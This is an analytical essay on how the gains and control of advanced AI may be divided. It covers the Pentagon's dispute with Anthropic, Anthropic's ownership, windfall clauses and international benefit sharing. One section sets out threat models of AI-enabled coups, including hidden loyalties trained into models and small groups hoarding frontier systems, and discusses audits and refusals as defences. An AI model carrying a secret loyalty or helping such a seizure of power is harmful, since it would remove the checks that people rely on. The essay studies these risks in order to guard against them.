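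Under the September ruling, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in defence work. Other agencies can still buy it, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The full court may yet change this. Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) describes a rehearing as likely, but the government opposed one in a court filing, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

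Both sides could manage without a deal. The Pentagon had other developers to buy from, and Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the quarter after the blacklisting, though Lin's March order had by then suspended much of the threat. This resembles the first row of the table, in which no developer is far ahead. One sign of how this might change is that the government, as Lin noted, was still discussing a collaboration with Anthropic on its Mythos model while describing the company as a danger.

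Anthropic, which built the model, and the agency that used it each wanted to decide what the model would do. The majority on the appeals court thought the model's built-in refusals gave a supplier power over military operations, while Anthropic considered them safeguards. Better alignment would not have settled whether the company or the agency should decide.

The case is still open more than nine months after the first order. METR estimates that AI systems' time horizons now double every 3.6 months. If they doubled at that rate throughout, they became about six times as long in that time.

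### Laws that arrive in time

New legislation is likely to take longer than the court case. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. They need 60 senators to overcome a filibuster (a minority's power to block a Senate vote), so four Republicans would have to join them. Trump opposes binding regulation of AI, and overriding a presidential veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. According to 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, a bill could probably overcome a filibuster, but overriding a veto would be very difficult at today's level of concern.

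Trump's term runs until January 2029. If an important law had to wait two years, the length of tasks AI systems can handle would double almost seven times at METR's pace, to about 100 times what it is now. The AI Futures Project's forecasters expect AI to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, before the next congressional election. If full automation arrives in 2040, Erdil's median date, voters would have at least six more chances to change Congress first.

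80,000 Hours suggests that Congress could move faster by passing measures both parties already support, such as stronger export controls, and by attaching others to bills the government cannot do without. Some Republicans and Democrats want stricter chip controls in this year's defence bill. States may act sooner than Congress, as Lau and colleagues point out, and Democrats will hold 30 of the 50 governorships.

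On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei proposed a way to slow the developers down as well. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) lists the main elements:

- risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally;
- independent testing, with government power to block unsafe models;
- outside evaluators inside companies, with access like an employee's;
- a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model can help develop its successors;
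- safety thresholds that companies must meet before going further.

The waiting period would change the government's bargaining position the most, because officials could examine a model before it had helped to build a better one. Anthropic already applies a 14-day wait to its own new frontier models, except for safety work. With steady doubling, the wait puts the newest model as far ahead of the models doing the research as a lead of the same length would put it ahead of a rival's.

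| Capability doubles every | Gap after a 14-day wait | Gap after a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.05 times | 1.4 times |
| 3.6 months | 1.1 times | 1.8 times |
| 1 month | 1.4 times | 8 times |

The same rule therefore holds developers back much more in a fast takeoff, when regulators most need the time, so companies have more reason to evade the rule.

A developer that slows down alone gives up part of its lead. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei called Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model by six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If the lead is four months, six weeks is more than a third of it. A national law would prevent this loss by making American rivals wait too, but it would not bind China, which Amodei put at rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind. If such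 a law imposed 90-day waits, and each delayed the next generation by the full 90 days, two generations would use up a six-month lead. The actual loss would be smaller, because people and older models would keep working during the wait.

Reactions to Amodei's proposals came from opposite directions. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), in the conservative magazine National Review, reported a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. The Democratic congressman Greg Casar thought the proposals far too weak. He and Senator Bernie Sanders have introduced bills that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal review process exists, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison. Neither bill has left committee.

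Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argued that the leading developers would write the rules because they can afford the most lawyers, and that newcomers would be shut out. If fewer companies reach the frontier, the government and other customers have fewer alternatives, so the remaining developers can demand more. However, rules that apply only to frontier models don't affect most small companies, and the cost of chips already keeps nearly all of them away from the frontier. Le Pogam also objected that Amodei said nothing about how to keep the regulators honest, which is harder to answer.

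None of the proposals on Common Dreams' list covers taxes, ownership or prices. They would give Congress time, and what the public gained would depend on how Congress used it.

### Who owns and controls Anthropic

Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus filed on 26 October for its share sale, almost completely separates who would receive the company's gains from who would decide how to use its models. Public investors can buy Class A shares, which carry a claim on profits and one vote each. A single Class F share, held by a company belonging to the seven founders, carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters and no claim on profits. A single Class T share belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that elects a majority of the board and also has no claim on profits.

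The table combines the filing with figures from the press. *Anthropic IPO* (Financial Express) reports that each founder has about 240 million shares. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that 846.8 million shares were about 5% of the company, which implies a total of roughly 17 billion shares. Fortune (2026) put Google's stake at about 14% in June, before the sale.

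| Holder | Rough share of the company | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Seven founders | 10%, or 2% after their planned gifts | 50.1% of ordinary votes, plus about 11% through their own shares |
| Google | 14% | Non-voting shares |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | 5% | Non-voting shares |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects a majority of the board |
| Other holders | The rest | Less than 39% of ordinary votes |

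The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity. At the offering price of $83 a share, their combined holding after the sale was worth about $139 billion, so the gifts would come to about $111 billion and leave each founder with around $4 billion. They would keep the Class F vote. A majority of the founders decides how to use it, so four people can decide most shareholder votes. If no majority agrees, the Class F vote follows the split among Class A shareholders. The founders lose the Class F share once their holding company has had fewer than three of them in it for 90 days.

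The trust's majority on the board is less secure than it sounds. The trust elects three of the seven directors, and the other shareholders, among whom the founders have a majority, elect three more. The trust nominates the seventh, but HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that a committee the founders are expected to control must approve the choice. Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust, and that it would run the company only after enough founders had left.

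The trustees include the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, the head of a national security think tank and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thought them suited to good corporate governance but not specifically to AI safety. Trustees choose their own successors. The trust agreement is not public, as loops (2026) noted in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, so outsiders cannot know exactly what it would take to remove or weaken the trust.

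The arrangement protects some decisions from shareholders who want quick profits. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh investors' interests against those of the people its conduct affects and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. The political scientist Sarah Kreps told reporters that the real test would come when public benefit became costly. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms was a small test, but there has not yet been a large one. Neither the government nor the public chooses any of the directors, so whether Anthropic keeps its commitments depends mainly on the founders while they stay and on the trustees afterwards.

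### What the public can still withhold

Citizens get a share of the gains partly because employers need workers, governments need taxpayers, and rulers need soldiers and officials who will carry out orders. AI that can do most jobs reduces each of these needs.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine called this *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), by analogy with the resource curse in countries that live off oil. A government that gets its income from oil has less reason to pay for schools or listen to taxpayers, because its income does not depend on them. Drago and Laine expect AI to have the same effect on governments and companies in general. Their argument does not require anyone to be malicious, only that a government loses little by investing less in its people.

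Suppose a government taxes labour income at 25% and capital income at 15%. The table shows its revenue for every 100 units of national output.

| Labour's share of output | Tax from labour | Tax from capital | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 15 | 6 | 21 |
| 20% | 5 | 12 | 17 |
| 0% | 0 | 15 | 15 |

Labour provides 71% of the revenue in the first row and 29% in the second. If output grew fivefold in the meantime, total revenue would still rise from 21 to 85. The government would be richer and much less dependent on workers.

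*Public Finance in the Age of AI*, by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, examines how governments could raise money as AI displaces workers. They expect taxes on consumption to become a main source of revenue, because people still spend money when they no longer earn wages. If AI systems come to use a growing share of what the economy produces, these taxes would no longer be enough, and governments would have to tax the AI systems. Such taxes can replace the revenue from workers, but not workers' ability to strike or leave for another employer.

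Speed affects wages too. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), by Korinek and Donghyun Suh, models a race between automation and capital accumulation. New machines and buildings raise the value of the work that people still do, while automation pushes more people into the remaining tasks. If automation far outpaces investment, wages can fall even before machines can do everything. If there are always enough tasks too complex to automate, wages may rise for ever.

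The main reply to Drago and Laine is that people can vote regardless of how useful they are at work. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll in November 2026 said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. But this is weak evidence about the future, because most voters still have jobs and politicians still need their taxes. Norway is the standard example of a country that found oil and still shares the proceeds widely, and Drago and Laine accept it as an exception. It was already a strong democracy when it found the oil, which suggests that countries with good institutions before AI arrives have much better prospects.

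People could also live on income from shares. Class A stock gives anyone who can afford it a part of Anthropic's profits, but most people own few shares, and according to Anthropic's filing, Class A holders generally cannot affect the outcome of a vote. Shareholders' income would depend on decisions by people they cannot remove and on the government continuing to protect their property.

Redistribution could be quite cheap if AI raises output enough. If wages are 60 out of a national output of 100, and AI eliminates them while raising output to 1,000, the government could replace every lost wage with 6% of output. If output has only reached 120 when the wages disappear, replacing them would take 50%. Redistribution would therefore be hardest early on, if AI replaces workers faster than the economy grows, which is more likely in a sudden takeoff. Once growth has caught up, redistribution would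 be affordable, but those with power might no longer have a reason to pay for it.

### Seizure of power by a small group

All of this assumes that developers, governments and citizens keep bargaining. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider how a few people could use AI to take power and stop bargaining. Even dictators have needed many soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, and coups have failed when those people refused, but AI that can do their jobs removes this check.

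Unlike loss of control over AI, this danger remains even if alignment is solved, because aligned AI would also obey an operator who wanted to overthrow the government. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways this could happen.

- A head of state or another leader replaces human staff with AI systems that are loyal to that person and not to the law.
- Somebody inside a developer gives its models a secret loyalty, which spreads as governments and armies adopt them.
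- A small group has sole access to the best AI for planning, hacking or designing weapons.

The last of these depends most on the lead and on takeoff speed. If capability doubles monthly, a group could gain an enormous advantage by keeping its best models to itself for six months. The group might be a handful of people in one company, acting without the rest of the company knowing. In a slow takeoff, other institutions would have comparable AI, which they could use to detect or resist the plan.

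Secret loyalties are harder to judge because no reliable test can currently rule one out, so an army would have to trust the developer's account of how it trained the model. The Pentagon raised a milder version of this worry when it argued that Anthropic might alter Claude to block military operations. Judge Lin found no evidence for this and wrote that Anthropic had no backdoor access to models running on national security systems. But a loyalty trained into a model before delivery would not require such access.

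Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, outside experts to audit the systems for hidden loyalties, and several institutions to share access to the most capable ones. Anthropic defended its refusals on mass surveillance of citizens and on weapons without human control, both of which would be very useful in a coup. Such limits do not restrain a government that can remove them whenever it likes, but if only the developer can change them, the public has to trust the few people who control the developer. It would be safest to require more than one institution to consent to any change, but this would also be slower, and a government that feared losing a race might not accept it.

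Nobody has yet used AI to carry out a coup, so the argument rests on reasoning about what AI will be able to do. Armies still consist mostly of people, and building enough robots to replace them would take years unless factories became far faster. This makes a sudden takeover by force less likely in the near future. It does less to prevent a gradual takeover, in which a government saves money by replacing its soldiers and officials a few at a time, until too few are left to block an order by refusing it.

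## Agreements to share the gains before anyone has won

Workers, followers and slow-moving governments lose bargaining power as AI improves, so they have good reason to agree early on how to divide the gains. The eventual winner may also have a reason, as long as it does not yet know it will win.

Take two parties with an even chance of coming out ahead. The winner will get 99% of the gains and the loser 1%, unless they agree now to take half each. Suppose that each extra unit matters less to a party the more it already has, so that doubling its share is always worth the same. The natural logarithm has this property:

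value of the agreement = ln 0.5 = −0.69

value of the gamble = ½ ln 0.99 + ½ ln 0.01 = −2.31.

For a party that values each additional unit less than the last, the gamble is only as good as a certain share of about 10%, so two such parties should both agree to a guaranteed 50% each. A party that values every unit equally is indifferent, because the gamble also gives it 50% on average.

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, compare such an agreement to insurance. Nobody is sure who will build the most advanced AI, or when or where, and most people dislike large risks to their wealth. Bostrom and his coauthors think people feel the same about power, and that most would rather be certain of controlling their own life than have a 10% chance of controlling ten people's lives.

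A fast takeoff makes this insurance more valuable, because the winner and the loser are likely to end up further apart.

| Winner's and loser's shares | Certain share worth as much as the gamble |
|---|---|
| 60% and 40% | 49% |
| 80% and 20% | 40% |
| 99% and 1% | 10% |

The parties can get most of the benefit without agreeing to an even split. Suppose one party would end up with 99% and the other with 1% if they had no agreement, and each promises the other a fraction of whatever it gets.

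| Fraction promised | Winner keeps | Loser gets | Equivalent certain share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 1% | 10% |
| 5% | 94% | 6% | 24% |
| 20% | 79% | 21% | 40% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A favourite can also gain from an agreement to share. A party that values resources logarithmically would accept an even split unless its chance of winning was above about 85%. With a 99% chance, it would refuse anything below about 95% of the total. In a fast takeoff, a party could go from accepting an even split to demanding about 95% within weeks, so the deal would probably have to come before the takeoff. A deal would also be harder to enforce afterwards, since a winner with 99% of everything has little to fear from anyone it has promised to pay.

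### Who values gains this way

Investors often have little need for developers to insure one another by agreeing to share the gains, because somebody who owns shares in every leading developer does about equally well whichever one wins. Founders, staff and governments find it harder to spread their risk.

Individuals usually value extra money less as they get richer, at least when they are buying things for themselves. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and Will MacAskill expect very rich people to spend more of any extra money on wants that are harder to satisfy. These could be altruistic, but they could also be for ever more years of bliss or galaxies to collect. Great wealth does not appear to make today's billionaires generous. They own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away about $50 billion a year,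 or 6% of that return.

The desire to be ahead of other states is the hardest to insure. If a state cares only about being ahead, and counts a tie as half a win, an even split is worth as much to it as an even chance of winning. A state gains from a deal only if it fears falling behind more than it wants to lead. Many states probably do, because a state that falls far enough behind could lose its independence.

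Other wants would take only a small share of output to satisfy if the economy grew enough. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn calculated that 5% of world output could give everyone on Earth $40,000 a year once the economy had grown 50 to 75 times from its 2017 level, or about six doublings. They thought it could be crucial whether an extremely rich state gave 0.1% rather than nothing, but that increasing the share from 0.1% to 10% might matter little.

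This also affects when to bargain. Suppose someone values the first unit of resources at 10 points and each further unit at 0.001 points. Before the first unit is secure, they would give up a claim to almost 10,000 extra units to guarantee it. Once it is secure, the other side has to compensate them fully for every unit they give up. Moorhouse and MacAskill make the general point that people can be much easier to satisfy before they are rich.

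People who want different things can also trade. In one of the essay's examples, most people want a pleasant version of ordinary life, and a minority wants as much happiness as possible anywhere in the universe. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority all the other reachable galaxies, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. Two sides have much less to trade if both want as much as possible of the same thing.

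### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), the best-known proposal for companies, is a contract in which AI developers would promise to donate part of any extremely large profits. They would sign it before any of them had a serious prospect of earning such profits. The amount depends on a company's profits as a share of gross world product, the total output of the world economy.

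| Profits as a share of world output | Donated from profits in this band |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

"The Windfall Clause" gives the example of a company that makes $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. The company owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2.412 trillion ($24.12 billion), and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion ($464 billion). The total is $488.12 billion, a little under 10% of its profits. The rates work like income tax bands, and the company always keeps at least half of any extra profit.

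O'Keefe and colleagues left open who would distribute the money, but suggested retraining and support for people who lose their jobs. They accepted that taxes might be better overall. But a contract requires the agreement of a few companies instead of a political majority, and the money can go to people in other countries.

Promising to share a windfall has a low expected cost because a windfall is unlikely. For a company with a 1% chance of such profits, *The Windfall Clause* puts the expected cost at about $650 million in 2010 dollars, some 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. This estimate reduces the value of the payments by 10% for each year of delay. The more usual method, dividing by 1.1 for each year, gives about $980 million, which is still small for a leading developer. The report also argues that American courts would allow the promise, because they judge a company's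 gift by its expected cost at the time.

The profit trigger is a bigger problem than the cost. Nvidia's latest quarterly operating profit, annualised, is about $310 billion, or roughly 0.3% of world output, so Nvidia would already owe about $2 billion a year. Anthropic, which is losing money, would owe nothing. A developer that put all its income into robot factories and data centres might report little profit while it became dominant, and a fast takeoff would give it the most reason to reinvest. O'Keefe and colleagues hoped that careful drafting would prevent some avoidance, but did not expect a contract to stop a company determined to break it.

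### Whether a windfall clause would reduce racing

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, asked whether the promise would also make companies more careful. In their model, each company has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, but safety slows it down. The company with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner's safety is 0.4, there is a 60% chance of a disaster that leaves everyone with nothing.

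The model also includes enmity, which measures how much a company minds losing. At 0.5, a rival's victory is worth half as much to the company as its own. If everybody knows everybody else's capability, then

winner's safety = lead in capability ÷ enmity,

up to a maximum of 1. A clause under which the winner donates a fraction τ of the prize reduces the enmity that matters, because winner and loser value the donated part equally:

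effective enmity = enmity × (1 − τ) ÷ (1 − τd).

Here d is the loss from donating a dollar instead of keeping it. If companies think a donated dollar is worth 80 cents, d is 0.2. The table uses d = 0.2, a lead of 0.2, and enmity of 0.5.

| Share of prize pledged | Effective enmity | Chance of avoiding disaster | Winner's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 40% | 0.40 |
| 50% | 0.28 | 72% | 0.65 |
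| 65.2% | 0.20 | 100% | 0.87 |
| 100% | 0 | 100% | 0.80 |

The leader is better off giving away two-thirds of the prize than racing for all of it, because sharing makes it much more likely to survive to collect the rest. Companies are more willing to sign a sharing agreement when the race is more dangerous, for example when there are more companies or their capabilities are closer.

The clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, and companies gain from it only if they value the causes that receive the money. With two companies, enmity of 0.5 and a typical spread of capabilities, both gain from pledging the whole prize before they know who is ahead, provided they value a donated dollar at about 60 cents or more. A leader whose lead is at least as large as the enmity is already fully safe, so it would lose by joining. A company that pulled far ahead in a fast takeoff could be in this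 position.

Solving alignment would remove most of the benefit of these agreements. With no risk of disaster, the same formulas imply that two companies with enmity of 0.5 would still sign one before knowing who was ahead, but only if they valued a donated dollar at 75 cents or more. A company that knew it was going to win would refuse to sign.

Bova and colleagues conclude that the promise to share is credible because companies rarely want to leave the agreement as they learn more about their rivals. That reason applies before anyone has won. In the table, a winner that had already avoided disaster would get 1 by keeping everything and 0.87 by paying. They acknowledge that a winner might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings, but their model does not include the winner's decision whether to pay.

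### OpenAI's profit cap

In 2019 OpenAI set up a similar arrangement within one company, a "capped-profit" business in which investors and employees could earn only up to a fixed multiple of what they put in. Anything above that belonged to OpenAI's nonprofit parent. The cap for first-round investors was 100 times their investment, so $10 million could return at most $1 billion.

*Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”* reports that OpenAI negotiated the profit cap with each investor and expected to set lower caps in later rounds. It also cites press reports from 2023 that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, it would double in less than four years.

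OpenAI replaced the arrangement in October 2025. OpenAI's *Our structure* explains that the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the company but holds ordinary shares, and that all shareholders gain proportionally if the company's value rises. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, valued the Foundation's shares at about $130 billion and said it would get more shares if the company reached a certain valuation. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI completes for-profit restructuring and grants Microsoft a 27% stake*, reported that Microsoft received 27% of the company and kept access to OpenAI's technology through 2032.

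To see how this changed the division, suppose investors put in $10 billion with returns capped at 100 times their investment, and the nonprofit gets everything above the cap. Under the new structure, the nonprofit instead owns a quarter of the shares. If the company pays out $1 trillion, the nonprofit gets nothing under the cap and $250 billion from the shares. If the company pays out $10 trillion, the nonprofit gets $9 trillion under the cap and $2.5 trillion from the shares. The shares are better for the nonprofit up to about $1.3 trillion, and the cap is better above that. The new structure therefore gives the nonprofit valuable assets now, but a smaller share of the extreme payouts that the cap was meant for.

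OpenAI made this change without a takeoff or a decisive lead, mainly because it needed to attract investors. A developer's promise to itself is likely to come under similar pressure, especially when the developer needs money to keep up with rivals.

### Open Global Investment

Governments and citizens could instead buy a share of the gains in advance. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that private companies develop advanced AI and let people and governments around the world, including rival states, invest in them. The home government would regulate the companies but promise not to seize them. Investors would receive profits in proportion to their shares, so nobody would have to decide whether a windfall had occurred. Ordinary property law would be the investors' main protection.

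Rivals could use such investments to insure each other. If two parties each owned 20% of the other's AI industry, and AI brought in all the gains, the 20% row of the earlier table would apply. At the price Anthropic reached in its share sale, 20% of the company would cost about $300 billion, which a large state could afford. Bostrom suggests 20% as a possible limit for any one country. He does not expect investment to persuade China to give up its own AI projects, but thinks it might make the race less urgent.

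Bostrom compares the inequality of this arrangement with that of an American government project. He estimates that world share ownership has a Gini coefficient of about 0.90 to 0.92, where 0 means everybody owns the same amount and 1 means one person owns everything. A project that Americans owned equally and nobody else owned would score 0.96, because about 96% of the world's people live elsewhere. The difference is small, and people without savings would get little from either. Governments and charities could buy shares for them. The American programme Trump Accounts, described in Reuters' *Anthropic's Tom Brown plans to donate to Trump's investment accounts for kids* (2026), does something similar on a small scale, with $1,000 investment accounts for citizens born between 2025 and 2028.

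Anthropic's share sale moved slightly towards Bostrom's model, but it gave buyers almost no influence, whereas Bostrom wants foreign investors to have some say in how companies develop AI.

The main danger is seizure by the home government. Bostrom thinks AI companies would be more tempting targets than arms manufacturers, because they could make enormous profits while employing few people and perhaps putting many others out of work. To prevent this, he relies partly on politicians and wealthy people owning shares, which gives them a personal reason to oppose a seizure. He also suggests that companies keep some data centres and copies of their model weights abroad, though Trump has ruled out building data centres there.

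### Public funds and equity stakes

A government could also take a share for its citizens without making them pay. In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would invest in AI developers and in companies that use AI, giving every American citizen a stake. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had raised the idea of a government stake with President Trump in 2025, according to *US government could take a stake in OpenAI* (Thubron, 2026). Trump publicly supported the idea in June, telling reporters, "You make them a partnership in this revolution," as quoted in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

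Altman suggested that OpenAI and other developers each give 5% of their shares to a national fund (RTTNews, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Proposes 5% Equity Stake*, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill in June for a one-time 50% tax on the stock of major AI companies. For a company worth $1.5 trillion, like Anthropic, 5% would be $75 billion, or roughly $220 for each American, and 50% would be about $2,200 each. Neither amount would replace a wage today. But the shares would gain most in value if AI companies took over much of the economy, which is when workers would most need the income.

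Existing shareholders would pay for the stake by owning a smaller part of the company. The stake has no profit threshold that a company could avoid reaching, but a company could still weaken it by issuing more shares or moving its best business elsewhere. The government would have to defend its claim as a shareholder, and Altman's plan would probably need Congress's approval. Anthropic has reportedly not joined the talks.

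Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, suggests that the government take non-voting shares, or warrants (rights to buy shares later at a set price), in companies that benefit from public computing power or contracts. The returns could pay for retraining and public access to AI, or go directly to citizens, as some of the returns from Alaska's oil fund do. Kalash expects the companies to gain political cover. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, is more suspicious and raises the possibility that they want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own trouble making a profit. A deal could still be good for the public, but the public should weigh what it gives up. For example, if the government owned 5% of a $1.5 trillion company, a safety rule that cut the company's value by a tenth would cost the government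 $7.5 billion.

The US government has some experience of taking stakes in companies. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* counted 43 deals for shares or warrants since Trump's second term began. The government's $8.9 billion stake in Intel rose in value to $61 billion and then fell to about $41 billion. A leading AI developer is unlikely to sell its shares at such a low price.

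### Sharing with other countries

An American fund would pay Americans, so other countries would need arrangements of their own. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, by Clare, Manning and Dennis, summarises a 2025 report that they wrote with colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI. The report describes three approaches: sharing the resources used to build AI (such as computing power), sharing access to AI systems, and sharing profits. The approaches differ in what the leader risks and in how easily it can stop sharing.

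| What the leader shares | Can it stop later? | What it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in the other country | Not easily | A stronger rival |
| Access to its models | Yes, at any time | Distillation |
| Model weights | No | Immediate diffusion |
| Money | Yes, at any time | Little, unless the money buys chips |

The safest forms for the leader are therefore the least reliable for the country receiving them. Chips also give the recipient something to bargain with. In the earlier example of a 75 to 25 split, chips that raised what the follower would get without a deal from 10 to 20 would change the split to 70 to 30. Access that the leader can withdraw would leave that figure at 10 and the split unchanged.

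A leader can reduce the risk by sharing only its older models, or by giving chips to countries that are unlikely to become rivals. In a fast takeoff, a promise of access would soon be worth little unless it also covered new models.

Countries without frontier AI have little to offer in return for a share of the gains. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) note in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* that rivalry between the United States and China strongly influences who benefits, which suggests that the two powers will share with countries whose support they want. What such countries can offer is worth most before AI and robots reduce the leader's need for it, so it makes sense for them to ask for chips or shares now instead of payments later.

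Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn also give a moral argument that does not depend on bargaining power. A girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would suffer in any catastrophe it caused, so fairness requires that she also share in the benefits. Solving alignment would reduce the risk she faces but would not protect her from a war over AI. A leader that cares even slightly about fairness could meet this requirement by giving up very little, but nothing would force it to.

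### When the winner can rewrite the terms

Most of these arrangements depend on courts or governments still being able to make the winner pay. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers an intelligence explosion in which the first project automates more than 99% of the economy, quickly builds an army and disarms every other military without bloodshed. That project could then choose whether to give any power back. Even a less extreme takeoff could undermine older agreements. Bostrom and colleagues point out that such agreements might no longer fit the new conditions.

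Bostrom's paper on global investment suggests giving foreign countries a technical veto. For example, nine countries could each hold a cryptographic key, and the data centres would run only while at least four of them kept sending signed messages. If the home government seized foreign investors' shares, any six could shut the data centres down by stopping their messages. The home government could still try to remove the mechanism or build data centres without it, so the veto would help most if replacing the hardware took longer than the investors needed to respond.

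A promise to share gains can be worth having even if the winner might not keep it. In the example where each party promises the other 20% of its gains, suppose there is an even chance that the winner pays. The agreement is then worth as much as a guaranteed share of about 20%, compared with 10% for no agreement and 40% if the winner always pays. The loser gives up nothing by signing, and the winner can afford to pay.

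The calculation changes if a follower has to give up its own AI programme in exchange, because it then has no chance of winning and depends entirely on the promise. If there is an even chance that the leader pays, the deal is worth only about 4.5%, less than half the value of continuing to compete. The follower should accept only if it thinks the leader is at least 76% likely to pay. A larger promised share would lower that threshold, as would receiving chips or shares before it stops.
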